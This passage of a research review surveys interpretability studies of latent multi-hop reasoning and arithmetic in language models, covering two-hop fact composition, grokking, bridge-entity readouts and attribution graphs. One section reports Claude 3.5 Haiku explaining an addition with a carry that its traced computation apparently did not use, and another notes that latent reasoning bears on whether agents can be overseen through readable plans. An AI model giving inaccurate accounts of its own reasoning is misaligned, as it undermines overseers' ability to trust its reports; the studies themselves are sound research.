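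The same-document result has a simpler explanation than two-hop reasoning. Russ and Showing now occur together, so the model can learn to associate them directly, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. When they put facts about three other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, it fell to chance, although the loss was still better than the baseline. A model that remembered only which cities were in Russ's document could produce the same pattern, because it would be guessing among four cities in the first case and eleven in the second. Counting how often the model named a wrong city from Russ's document would help distinguish this explanation from two-hop reasoning.

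### One invented fact and one known fact

The first version of the paper concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". A later version, revised and retitled, describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. The conclusion changed because of an added experiment in which only one of the two facts is invented.

The researchers made 17 small datasets that link fictional people to real things. With one, they taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. After fine-tuning, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance. A surname like Virtanen might hint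 at Finland in a dataset about countries of birth, but it doesn't help identify the creator of a programming language.

The authors conclude that success on real facts can be a false positive if the model memorised the answers, and failure on invented facts can be a false negative if it results from the artificial way the model learned them. The paper's first version had suggested that severe limits on latent reasoning might make AI agents easier to oversee, because they would have to plan in readable text. That argument assumed the limits were general, and Gemini 3 Pro's results in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* are evidence against this assumption.

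Both versions suggest the same cause for the failures. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs the representation it forms when "Hay" is an input, and nothing in training makes the input and output representations match.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a version of this idea. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. Shi adds a term to the training loss:

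L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" that person, and e is the original model's activation at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Training therefore pulls the activation for the description towards the model's usual activation for the entity. The added term raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49% on questions that combine an invented fact with a known one. Accuracy was 67% when the question named the real entity outright, so the term closed most of the gap between 17% and 67%.

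Patching gave similar results. After ordinary fine-tuning on altered facts about real people, Shi replaced the activation for the bridge with the original model's representation of the new entity. Across several methods of fine-tuning Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could still carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had left the bridge in a form that this step could not use. This is good evidence that such failures can come from how a model stores a fact. It may not explain the failures on fictional couples, because the original model had no information about Hay for a better representation to retrieve.

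### Small transformers trained from scratch

A fine-tuned model still carries whatever it learned before the experiment. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, removed this uncertainty by training eight-layer transformers on invented facts and nothing else. Their composition task has 2,000 entities, each linked to 20 others by relations chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question is a sequence of three symbols (h, r₁, r₂), and the rule for answering it is:

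(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

For example, the sequence "Barack, wife, born in" leads through Michelle to 1964. The model saw every individual fact in training, but the researchers never used 5% of these facts in two-hop training questions. From the other 95%, they built 7.2 two-hop training questions per fact and kept further combinations for testing.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of the questions that combined facts from the 95% in new ways. It took about 50 times as many steps to reach almost perfect accuracy on these questions. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. On questions that combined facts from the 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

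Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that composes facts stores the single facts in its lower layers and at most one more copy in its upper layers, for a total of no more than 80,000 entries. Training slowly favours the solution that stores less. The same count may also explain why Llama did not learn to compose the fictional couples. For each couple with a two-hop answer in the training data, memorising takes three entries: the marriage, the birthplace and the answer. Composing also takes three, the marriage and two copies of the birthplace, so it would have saved no storage. Balesni and colleagues list the low share of two-hop questions among the possible reasons for Llama's failure.

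Wang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity b using the logit lens and activation patching. With the lens, they could decode b at layer 5, at the position of r₁. They then replaced the activation there with one from a run that had a different relation in place of r₁ and a different answer. They counted how often this changed the original answer. At the start of grokking it rarely did, although b could already be decoded at that position. By the end, the answer changed much more often.

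We should expect b to be decodable early. The model reads from left to right, so its activation over r₁ is the same whether or not r₂ follows, and in the single-fact question it has to answer b at that point. A researcher who used only the lens would have found the known intermediate even though the model was mostly answering from memory.

Counting changed answers shows that the model uses the activation, but not that it uses the information about b in it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the set-up with a stricter test. They replaced the activation with one from a different fact that also ends in b. If the model uses only b, the answer should stay the same. Early in training, the answer often changed. It stayed the same more often as accuracy on new combinations rose, which suggests that the model had developed one representation of b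 that it used whichever fact led to b. Replacing the activation with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring that position.

### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

When Wang and colleagues tested combinations of facts from the 5%, they found b at layer 5 as usual, but the final answer was wrong. The lower layers had done the first hop, but the upper layers could not look up the required fact about b because they held copies only of facts that had served as second hops in training.

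Zhang and colleagues separated the two hops to check this. They also trained a looped version that runs the same four layers twice, so that a fact stored for the first hop is available for the second.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used in training combinations | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in training combinations | Improves late in training | 97% |
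| Used in training combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

An ordinary transformer thus fails when the second fact has never been part of a combination, whatever the first fact is. This fits the results with Llama. In the test questions about fictional couples, both facts had appeared only alone. The fact about Scala's creator, by contrast, may well have appeared in pretraining as the second step of a longer inference, and only the link from Nadia to Scala was new. If this explanation is right, a model should do badly when the first fact is known and the second is invented.

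*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* gives independent support by measuring how much information small transformers store. It reports that they have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently, but not when they can write a chain of thought.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison task, the model learns attributes such as age for 1,000 entities and has to say which of two entities is younger. They again kept some single facts, this time 10%, out of all training comparisons. After grokking, the model also made correct comparisons that used these facts. It can look up both ages at once, each at its own entity's symbol, and compare them in the upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact in the lower layers, and it stores every fact there whether or not the fact has appeared in a comparison.

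In a harder version, the researchers withheld some entities' ages and gave only comparisons with other entities. The model answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, and when asked directly, it gave most of the missing ages correctly. These intermediate values had not appeared in any training document, so the model must have inferred them. But it may have inferred and stored them during training, in which case it only had to look them up when it answered.

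### Shortcuts that arise during training

Controlling the documents does not rule out every shortcut. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on single facts, a → b and b → c, and never on a two-hop question. The models failed to get from a to c, but succeeded when the researchers added the trivial task b → b.

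One of these models was too simple to work out b before looking for c. It gives each input symbol a fixed set of scores for the possible answers and adds the scores up. Training on b → b and b → c gives the symbol b high scores for both b and c. The symbol a must also have a high score for b, and training favours solutions in which symbols share patterns, so a acquires a high score for c as well. The model therefore associates a directly with c, although no document mentions the two entities together.

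The shortcut works less well as the number of relations grows, and a standard GPT-2 model lost accuracy in much the same way, which suggests that it relied on a similar shortcut. Llama's 20% score on questions like the one about Nadia therefore shows that it combined facts from separate sources, but not that it computed "Scala" on the way to "Odersky" when it answered, because fine-tuning could have linked Nadia to Odersky directly.

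### Control and realism

The more control researchers have over the data, the less the model or its training resembles the systems people use. Questions about real facts test those systems directly, but nobody outside the companies that built them can check what they memorised. Fine-tuning on fictional couples gives control over both facts, but Llama was trained on these facts in a single pass through 68,580 short question-and-answer pairs, whereas its pretraining data mentioned Scala in many different contexts. Training from scratch gives control over all the data, but the facts are random links and the questions are only three symbols long.

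Wang and colleagues accept that their setup differs from practical use, arguing that solid results in an artificial setting are worth more than realistic claims based on poorly controlled data. They also tested some of the differences and found the same pattern with larger models and with two-token names. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, where accuracy on combinations of two isolated facts was 66%, compared with 84% for the artificial symbols. This difference from practical use matters more for longer chains. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data such small models need grows exponentially with the number of hops, and it is hard to say how much equivalent training ordinary text provides.

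Mixing one invented fact with one known fact is a useful compromise, because the model learned the bridge entity in the ordinary way while the researcher still controls the link to it. This design is better at showing that a model can combine facts than that it can't. A single well-controlled success refutes the claim that language models never combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, but a failure applies only to facts learned in the way the experiment taught them, as the change from zero to 20% in the same Llama model shows.

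## Where the unstated entity appears inside the model

A model that answers a two-hop question correctly may have worked out the bridge entity early, late or not at all. If it follows the two facts in order, then to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it would identify John Lennon in earlier layers and use later ones to get from him to Yoko Ono. Small transformers trained from scratch match this pattern, but full-size language models match it less well. In the eight-layer model of Zhang and colleagues, the logit lens detected the bridge by layer 5, and the answer became more probable at the position of the second relation only after that layer.

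### Reading the bridge and moving it back

The main evidence for this order in ordinary language models comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. They tested six models on questions built from Wikidata, after removing those a model could answer with either the song or the word "performer" left out. For each model, they compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could state both facts.

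They read the activations with Patchscopes, a tool in which the model itself describes an activation:

1. Run the question and save the activation over "Imagine" at one layer.
2. Prepare a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder.
3. Run the second prompt with the saved activation in place of the placeholder's, and let the model continue the text.
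4. Count the bridge as found if any of three continuations names John Lennon.

Depending on the model, this method found the bridge at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, and the answer at the last token of the question in 71% to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge over "Imagine" | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
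|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the last token. But at the last token, the answer appeared before the bridge in three of the six models. These averages cover somewhat different questions, so they may not reflect the order within any one question. Still, they don't suggest that the model always carries "John Lennon" to the last token and looks up his spouse there. Both "spouse" and "performer" come before "Imagine" in the prompt, so the model could begin the second step at "Imagine".

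Biran and colleagues suggest that some questions fail because the model identifies the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs. They tested this with back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer, runs the question again, and inserts the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. If John Lennon appears only at layer 20, for example, moving that activation to layer 8 lets the layers in between process it. This produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

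These figures count a question as repaired if at least one pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, and Biran and colleagues do not offer a way to choose the right one in advance. Some repairs may therefore have occurred by chance because so many disturbances were tried. The timing of the bridge also gives only mixed support. On failed questions, the bridge appeared three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

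Shi tested the timing more directly by inserting a known entity at one layer at a time. The prompt described the bridge entity indirectly, for instance as a person's country of citizenship, and Shi replaced the activation at the end of this description with the model's own representation of the right country. In the two models tested, this could raise accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% they reached when the question named the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement helped at layers 2 to 10 and failed at late layers. A bridge that arrives late is therefore much less useful, but the model kept using the bridge position until about layer 24, so the two steps are not neatly split between the two halves of the network.

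### When the model answers with the bridge

A model can also fail because the bridge is too prominent. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied questions of the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold and the bridge is Maria. This word order is harder for a model that reads from left to right, because it has not yet seen "spouse" when it processes "mother". On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, LLaMA 2 7B gave the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge 42.4% of the time. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation, which here would mean naming Mozart's wife, Constanze.

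The researchers traced which neurons raised the score of the model's answer, and at which positions and layers. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, it had drawn more heavily on the activations over "mother" than when it answered correctly. Those activations hold the bridge, but because the model has not yet read "spouse" at that position, the upper layers there prepare to output "Maria", as they would for "Mozart's mother is". When the last position copies from these layers at around layer 28, only a few layers remain to find Maria's husband. These remaining layers raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score of "Maria" more.

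Yu and colleagues regard this as partly consistent with the idea that the bridge arrives too late. They propose back attention, an added component that lets lower layers use upper-layer activations from other positions. It improved the performance of four language models on five reasoning datasets. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since an additional route for information might help for other reasons. The bridge itself is a common wrong answer in other settings too. In Shi's experiments, models fine-tuned on altered facts named the bridge in 25% to 56% of their errors. So when a readout tool finds "Maria", it may be a step towards Leopold or the wrong answer the model is about to give.

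### Replacing Texas with California

One way to tell these apart is to change the bridge and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers first built a replacement model, which approximates Claude's activations with 30 million features. Features are units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how much each feature contributes to others, and grouped features with related meanings. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that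 promotes naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming groups raise the score of "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the capital-naming group, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude gave completions that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

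This is strong evidence that Claude can use a representation of the state to find the capital. But the graph also contains a connection from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut. Lin and colleagues also report direct associations between subject and answer when pretrained models correctly answer real two-hop questions.

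The swap does not measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer, because strongly activated California features could outweigh the direct connection. A researcher could compare the routes by putting Oakland in the prompt and holding the state features at Texas. An answer of "Austin" would mean that the route through the state is stronger, while "Sacramento" would suggest that the direct route is stronger.

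Lindsey and colleagues also chose this example from the cases where their method worked. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so we can't infer from this example how often Claude answers two-hop questions this way.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Longer chains are a harder test of the expected order because they have more than one bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE, whose questions have up to four hops and a recorded answer for every step. The questions were sorted by whether the model correctly answered the full question and each single-fact question. Of the 840 four-hop questions sorted for Llama, it answered 275 correctly along with all their single-fact questions. For another 397, it answered every single-fact question correctly but got the full question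 wrong. For the remaining 168, it got both the full question and at least one single-fact question wrong. GPT-J's correct group contained only 42 four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the correct group, at the last token of the subject and the last token of the question. For Llama, the average layers at which the entities first appeared were:

| Hops | First bridge, at the subject | First bridge, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
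|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge appeared at any token. The researchers call this layer-order inversion. Among individual questions where the tool found both entities, the final answer appeared in a strictly earlier layer than the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. In the paper's discussion, the researchers say that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages in the table but not of individual questions.

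The evidence is weaker for GPT-J, though with four hops its first bridge appeared before its final answer, as expected, at layers 5.4 and 9.5 on average. Llama's four-hop gap also depends on how the researchers clean the data. Patchscopes can produce nearly random text from early layers, and this text may name the right country or city by chance if it is a common one. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the questions, the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. When they applied the same rule to each question separately, it was 0.8.

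Recording the first appearance makes chance matches more of a problem. Suppose London appears in 2% of the tool's continuations, whatever activation the tool receives. With three continuations per layer, London would appear at least once in the first five layers for 26% of questions. When the answer is London, such a chance match would look like an early representation of the answer.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts related to the text so far, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them, rather than the model resolving the hops one by one. In their account, early recall of the final answer works somewhat like an intuition and can favour that answer before the model has worked through the steps. Entities from later in the chain were harder to find on the questions that the models failed despite knowing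 every fact, which fits this account. The account also explains back-patching as a way to strengthen early recall. However, the hop-by-hop account also predicts that back-patching will help, so its success isn't evidence for one account over the other.

To test whether early recall matters, the researchers added noise to the subject, saved the resulting activations, inserted them one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing early activations at the last few tokens had more effect than changing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, changing those at the last tokens had much less effect than changing those at the subject. Llama showed the clearest inversion but depended less than GPT-J on early activations at the last tokens, so it is doubtful that its early answer readings explain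 how it reaches its answers.

### What an unexpected order can mean

If a tool shows the answer before the bridge, the model may have used a different computation. It could treat "the capital of the state containing" as a single relation and go straight from Dallas to Austin. The group of correctly answered questions in *Layer-Order Inversion* does not rule this out, because a model can have learned every fact in a chain and still take a shortcut.

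The readout may also work better on answers than on bridges. Shi applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could recall. The entity was among the lens's ten highest tokens for 78% of the facts when the model was about to state it, but for at most 0.1% at every layer from 8 to 26 when the same entity served as a bridge. Patchscopes can distort the order in the opposite direction, because the model keeps computing after it receives the saved activation. It may work out "John Lennon" from "performer" and "Imagine" during the second run, and the tool would then report the bridge at a layer where the original run had not yet identified it.

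The model may also recall several candidates in parallel. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that middle layers activate a small set of candidate intermediates, such as several countries, and that the output layers activate a matching set of answers, such as their capitals. The countries still come before the capitals, so the recall is parallel only within each step. Inversion would require the model to recall an answer before it has recalled the corresponding intermediate.

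Changing the bridge and then reading the answer at every layer would help separate these explanations. Suppose a tool shows "Austin" at the last token before it shows "Texas" over "Dallas". The researcher would exchange only the part of the activation that represents Texas for the part that represents California, starting in the earliest layers and leaving the information about Dallas in place. The predictions are:

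| How the model reaches "Austin" | Early reading at the last token after the swap | Final answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Through Texas, which the tool detects late | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Through Texas and by direct recall in parallel | Austin | Whichever route is stronger |
| By direct recall alone | Austin | Austin |

An unchanged answer could also mean that the swap failed, so the researcher should check that the same swap makes the model name California when asked which state contains Dallas. The researcher should also run the tool on questions with other answers to see how often it returns "Austin" by chance. Another possibility is that the later position already holds the answer. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in their small transformer by also replacing the second relation's activation with one from a question with a different answer. The model could then recover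 the original answer only by using the bridge they inserted.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares swaps at different depths to test the order in which a model uses the intermediate and the answer. This order does not depend on when a tool first detects them. Shi replaced the bridge in three unedited models with a different entity, and 57% to 68% of the answers matched the new entity. This shows that the second step can use the bridge. But Shi replaced the whole activation, which may also have removed information about the original subject that a direct route would need.

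For chains with several bridges, the researcher would also have to check that changing the first bridge changes the next. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested such changes in models that process images and text. In one example, changing the country from Denmark to Jamaica changed the model's answer from CPH to SIN, although the airport code for Jamaica's capital, Kingston, is KIN. Changing the capital as well as the country gave better control over the answers. The model may have recalled the capital separately from the country, or the first change may have been too imprecise to make it recall Kingston. Checking which capital the model represents internally after changing only the country would help distinguish these explanations.

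## Arithmetic steps that ordinary language models may not take

A two-hop question leaves little doubt about which entity should link the two facts, but in arithmetic, several sequences of steps can lead to the same result. For example, (6 + 5) × 3 can be calculated by adding first, as taught at school, or by multiplying each number by 3 and then adding. A researcher who looks for the textbook step is therefore testing both whether the tool works and whether the model calculates the way people do.

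### When a variable gets its value

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models small systems of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Here B = 5 is the known intermediate. Solved examples in the prompt led the models to write out their steps, ending in "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6". The researchers tested whether a model had already worked out B, or even A, before it started writing. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position, with 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. They treated a variable as computed at the first position where a probe was more than 90% accurate.

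In an April 2025 version of the paper, probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7% before the model wrote anything. They also recovered a variable that the question did not need. The researchers concluded that models do single-step sums while reading the problem and longer calculations while writing out the steps. The final version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), concludes that models compute both variables only while writing. For the same model and type of problem, it reports that the probes' accuracy before writing was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A.

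The likely reason is that the researchers changed how they tested the probes. The results had to be single digits, so there are only 110 possible sums and differences of two digits. If the researchers split the problems at random, "2 + 3" would have appeared about 90 times in the training set and again in the test set. A probe could have learned to label that combination of symbols 5 even if the model had not added the numbers. In the final version, no expression appears in both the training and test sets.

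The new figures are still consistent with some early computation. Five of the nine models tested had exactly the same accuracy for A, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe scores by always naming the most common digit. The 50.5% accuracy for B is far above that, and it was 67.4% in the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Under the 90% threshold, all of these count as "not yet computed".

The causal tests changed too. In the earlier version, the researchers took a problem with B = 2 + 4 and replaced the activations at the end of that equation with those from B = 2 + 3. The model's answer always changed to match the replacement when it wrote its own steps, but never changed when it had to continue from the original steps, with 2 + 4 written out. They concluded that the early value of B affects the answer only through the text.

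However, the patched positions were the last digit of the equation and the punctuation after it, and that digit was the only difference between the two problems. The patch may just have turned a 4 into a 3, and the model may then have copied the 3 into its written steps and done the addition there. Taking the activations from B = 1 + 4 instead would distinguish the two explanations. If the activations encode the sum, B should change from 6 to 5, but if they encode only the last digit, B should stay at 6.

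In the final version, Kudo and colleagues patched one equation and four layers at a time while keeping the preceding text fixed. Changing "B = 2 + 3" in the written steps altered the value of B that the model wrote next, but changing the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on its written steps. But the required format made the model copy out each equation before solving it, so there was little need to use the equation in the original problem.

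A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to latent reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B had to give A immediately, it was right 77.8% of the time, and no probe reached the 90% threshold for either variable. That threshold was demanding, because a model that gets over a fifth of the answers wrong may also have the wrong B on many problems. The best probe for B reached 79.2%, close to the model's own accuracy. The result would be more informative if we knew whether the probe and the model failed on the same problems.

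*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B could answer over half of five-step problems without writing out the steps, but the paper's probes did not reliably detect the intermediate results. Either the probes missed these results or the model reached its answers without them.

### Chaining the visible numbers

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found that the order of the equations in training can determine which of these happens. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. The training problems had up to five steps, and the models had to answer without writing out the steps.

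When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model solved every new problem of up to five steps. It solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Patching showed that the first number's influence moved from the end of one equation to the end of the next in progressively deeper layers.

To find out what information the model was passing on, the researchers compared two changes to a problem that began "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5". Changing it to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" keeps d at 15, while "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" makes it 9. Activations from after the second equation had little effect on the answer when d stayed the same, and a larger effect when it changed. This suggests that the model passes on the value of d. An activation that held all the numbers without adding them would also pass this test, because 4, 6 and 5 have the same total as 4, 1 and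 10, but numbers spread over several positions would not.

The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens. When a token could attend to only six tokens, including itself, the model could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once the limit extended into the previous step. This is consistent with the model computing each result from the previous one.

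A model trained on shuffled equations did much worse, and its accuracy depended on how often a variable was subtracted. These are its results when the test equations were in the right order:

| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

Random guessing among the 23 possible answers would be right about 4% of the time. The model trained on ordered equations lost little accuracy as the number of subtracted variables rose, even on seven-step problems.

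Lin and colleagues explain the difference by a shortcut. The model ignores the variables and joins the visible numbers into one long sum, keeping the sign in front of each. Their example has two versions, and the correct answer to both is 22:

| Problem | Results when solved step by step | Running totals when chaining the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22 | 11, 0, 22 | 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 gives 11, 0, 22 |
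| m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22 | 11, 0, 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 gives 11, 22, 44 |

Subtracting m reverses the signs of the 16 and the 5, which the shortcut misses. A model could still chain the numbers correctly by reversing those signs, as in 11 − 16 + 5 + 22, but the low scores suggest this one did not.

The two methods produce the same intermediate values in the first version of the problem, so only the second version can be used to distinguish them. In the first version, a probe that found 11 and then 0 would seem to confirm step-by-step reasoning even if the model had not used m or z.

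Four large models from 2024 showed the same weakness on three-step problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did, whatever the order of the equations. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. But subtracting a variable might be harder even for a model that works step by step. The wrong answers are more informative than the scores, because a model that chains the numbers should give one particular wrong answer, 44.

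### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The textbook method for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the carried 1 to 3 and 5. The carry is the obvious known intermediate quantity. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They identified what each feature responds to by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording when the feature was active.

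The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths:

- The path for rough size combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The path for the last digit combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together, these are enough to identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model can do this without a carry, because the rough size already reflects both numbers in full.

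When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation, traced back from the answer 95, contained the same features as before and no sign of a carry. The graph captures only part of the computation, so a carry could still exist in the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

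They also tested the last-digit path in Claude itself. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 is active even in texts that are not about arithmetic, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit as expected. The test does not help answer the question about the carry, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

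A tool that finds no carry in this model may therefore be right, and an evaluation that marks it down would penalise a correct answer. It is just as easy to find a carry that the model does not use. The carry is 1 whenever the two last digits add up to at least 10, so a linear probe can work it out from separately stored digits, just as it can work out their sum. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 also reveals the carry, even if the model uses that feature only to get the final digit, 5. A tool that describes activations in words may also, like Claude, have learned the textbook account of addition, and may repeat it whatever the activations contain.

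The textbook step is sometimes present. Claude completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph includes features for 4 + 5. These push the model towards answering 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27. So the same model seems to use the partial sum a person would use here, although it adds two-digit numbers differently.

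### Narrow rules and longer sums

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already cast doubt on whether models use the textbook steps. The researchers used patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic in four open models, testing them on short problems such as 226 − 68. When they replaced the activations of all other components with their averages, the remaining ones accounted for 96% of the models' performance. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the answers right.

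Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158 until it becomes the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or memorised answers. They assigned 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of rule, though by a fairly loose criterion: a neuron had to match a rule on only a little over 60% of the relevant prompts.

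Other researchers describe the same ability as an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes both views and tries to connect them by tracing information through the layers of Llama 3 8B. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark, who take the algorithmic view, found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by combining two helices into a third. That paper also summarises earlier evidence that models represent numbers as a mixture of waves, with slow waves for the approximate size of the answer and fast ones for remainders.

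These accounts may be more similar than they seem. A neuron active for results from 150 to 180 could be responding to part of a slow wave, and one active for results ending in 5 could be responding to part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The combination of slow and fast waves also resembles the two paths in Claude. None of these descriptions of short sums requires a carry.

Sums with many digits are different because the model writes the answer one piece at a time, and a rough estimate of the total does not determine each digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for carries in these sums by training probes for the correct digit, the digit the model will write, the carry, and the sum of each column before reduction to one digit. It also measures the carry potential, a continuous quantity that reflects how much the other digits contribute. It interprets a digit that is too low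 by 1 as a missed carry and a digit that is too high by 1 as a carry added where there was none. According to *Close enough?*, such errors in ten-digit sums arise when noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

This makes a carry more plausible for long sums, but inferring one from the errors depends on the model adding each column correctly, which the study checks separately. A model that slightly misestimated the size of the remaining digits would also be off by 1. A graded carry signal falls between these two explanations because it is an estimate of size used as a carry.

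### Making rival accounts disagree

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside models, uses interventions to test whether a method has found the carry in addition. In 17 + 75, the carry is 1 and the answer is 92. If the method has located the carry, replacing it with the carry from 11 + 71, which is 0, should change the answer to 82. A low score could mean that the method failed or, as *MIB* acknowledges, that the models have no carry to find.

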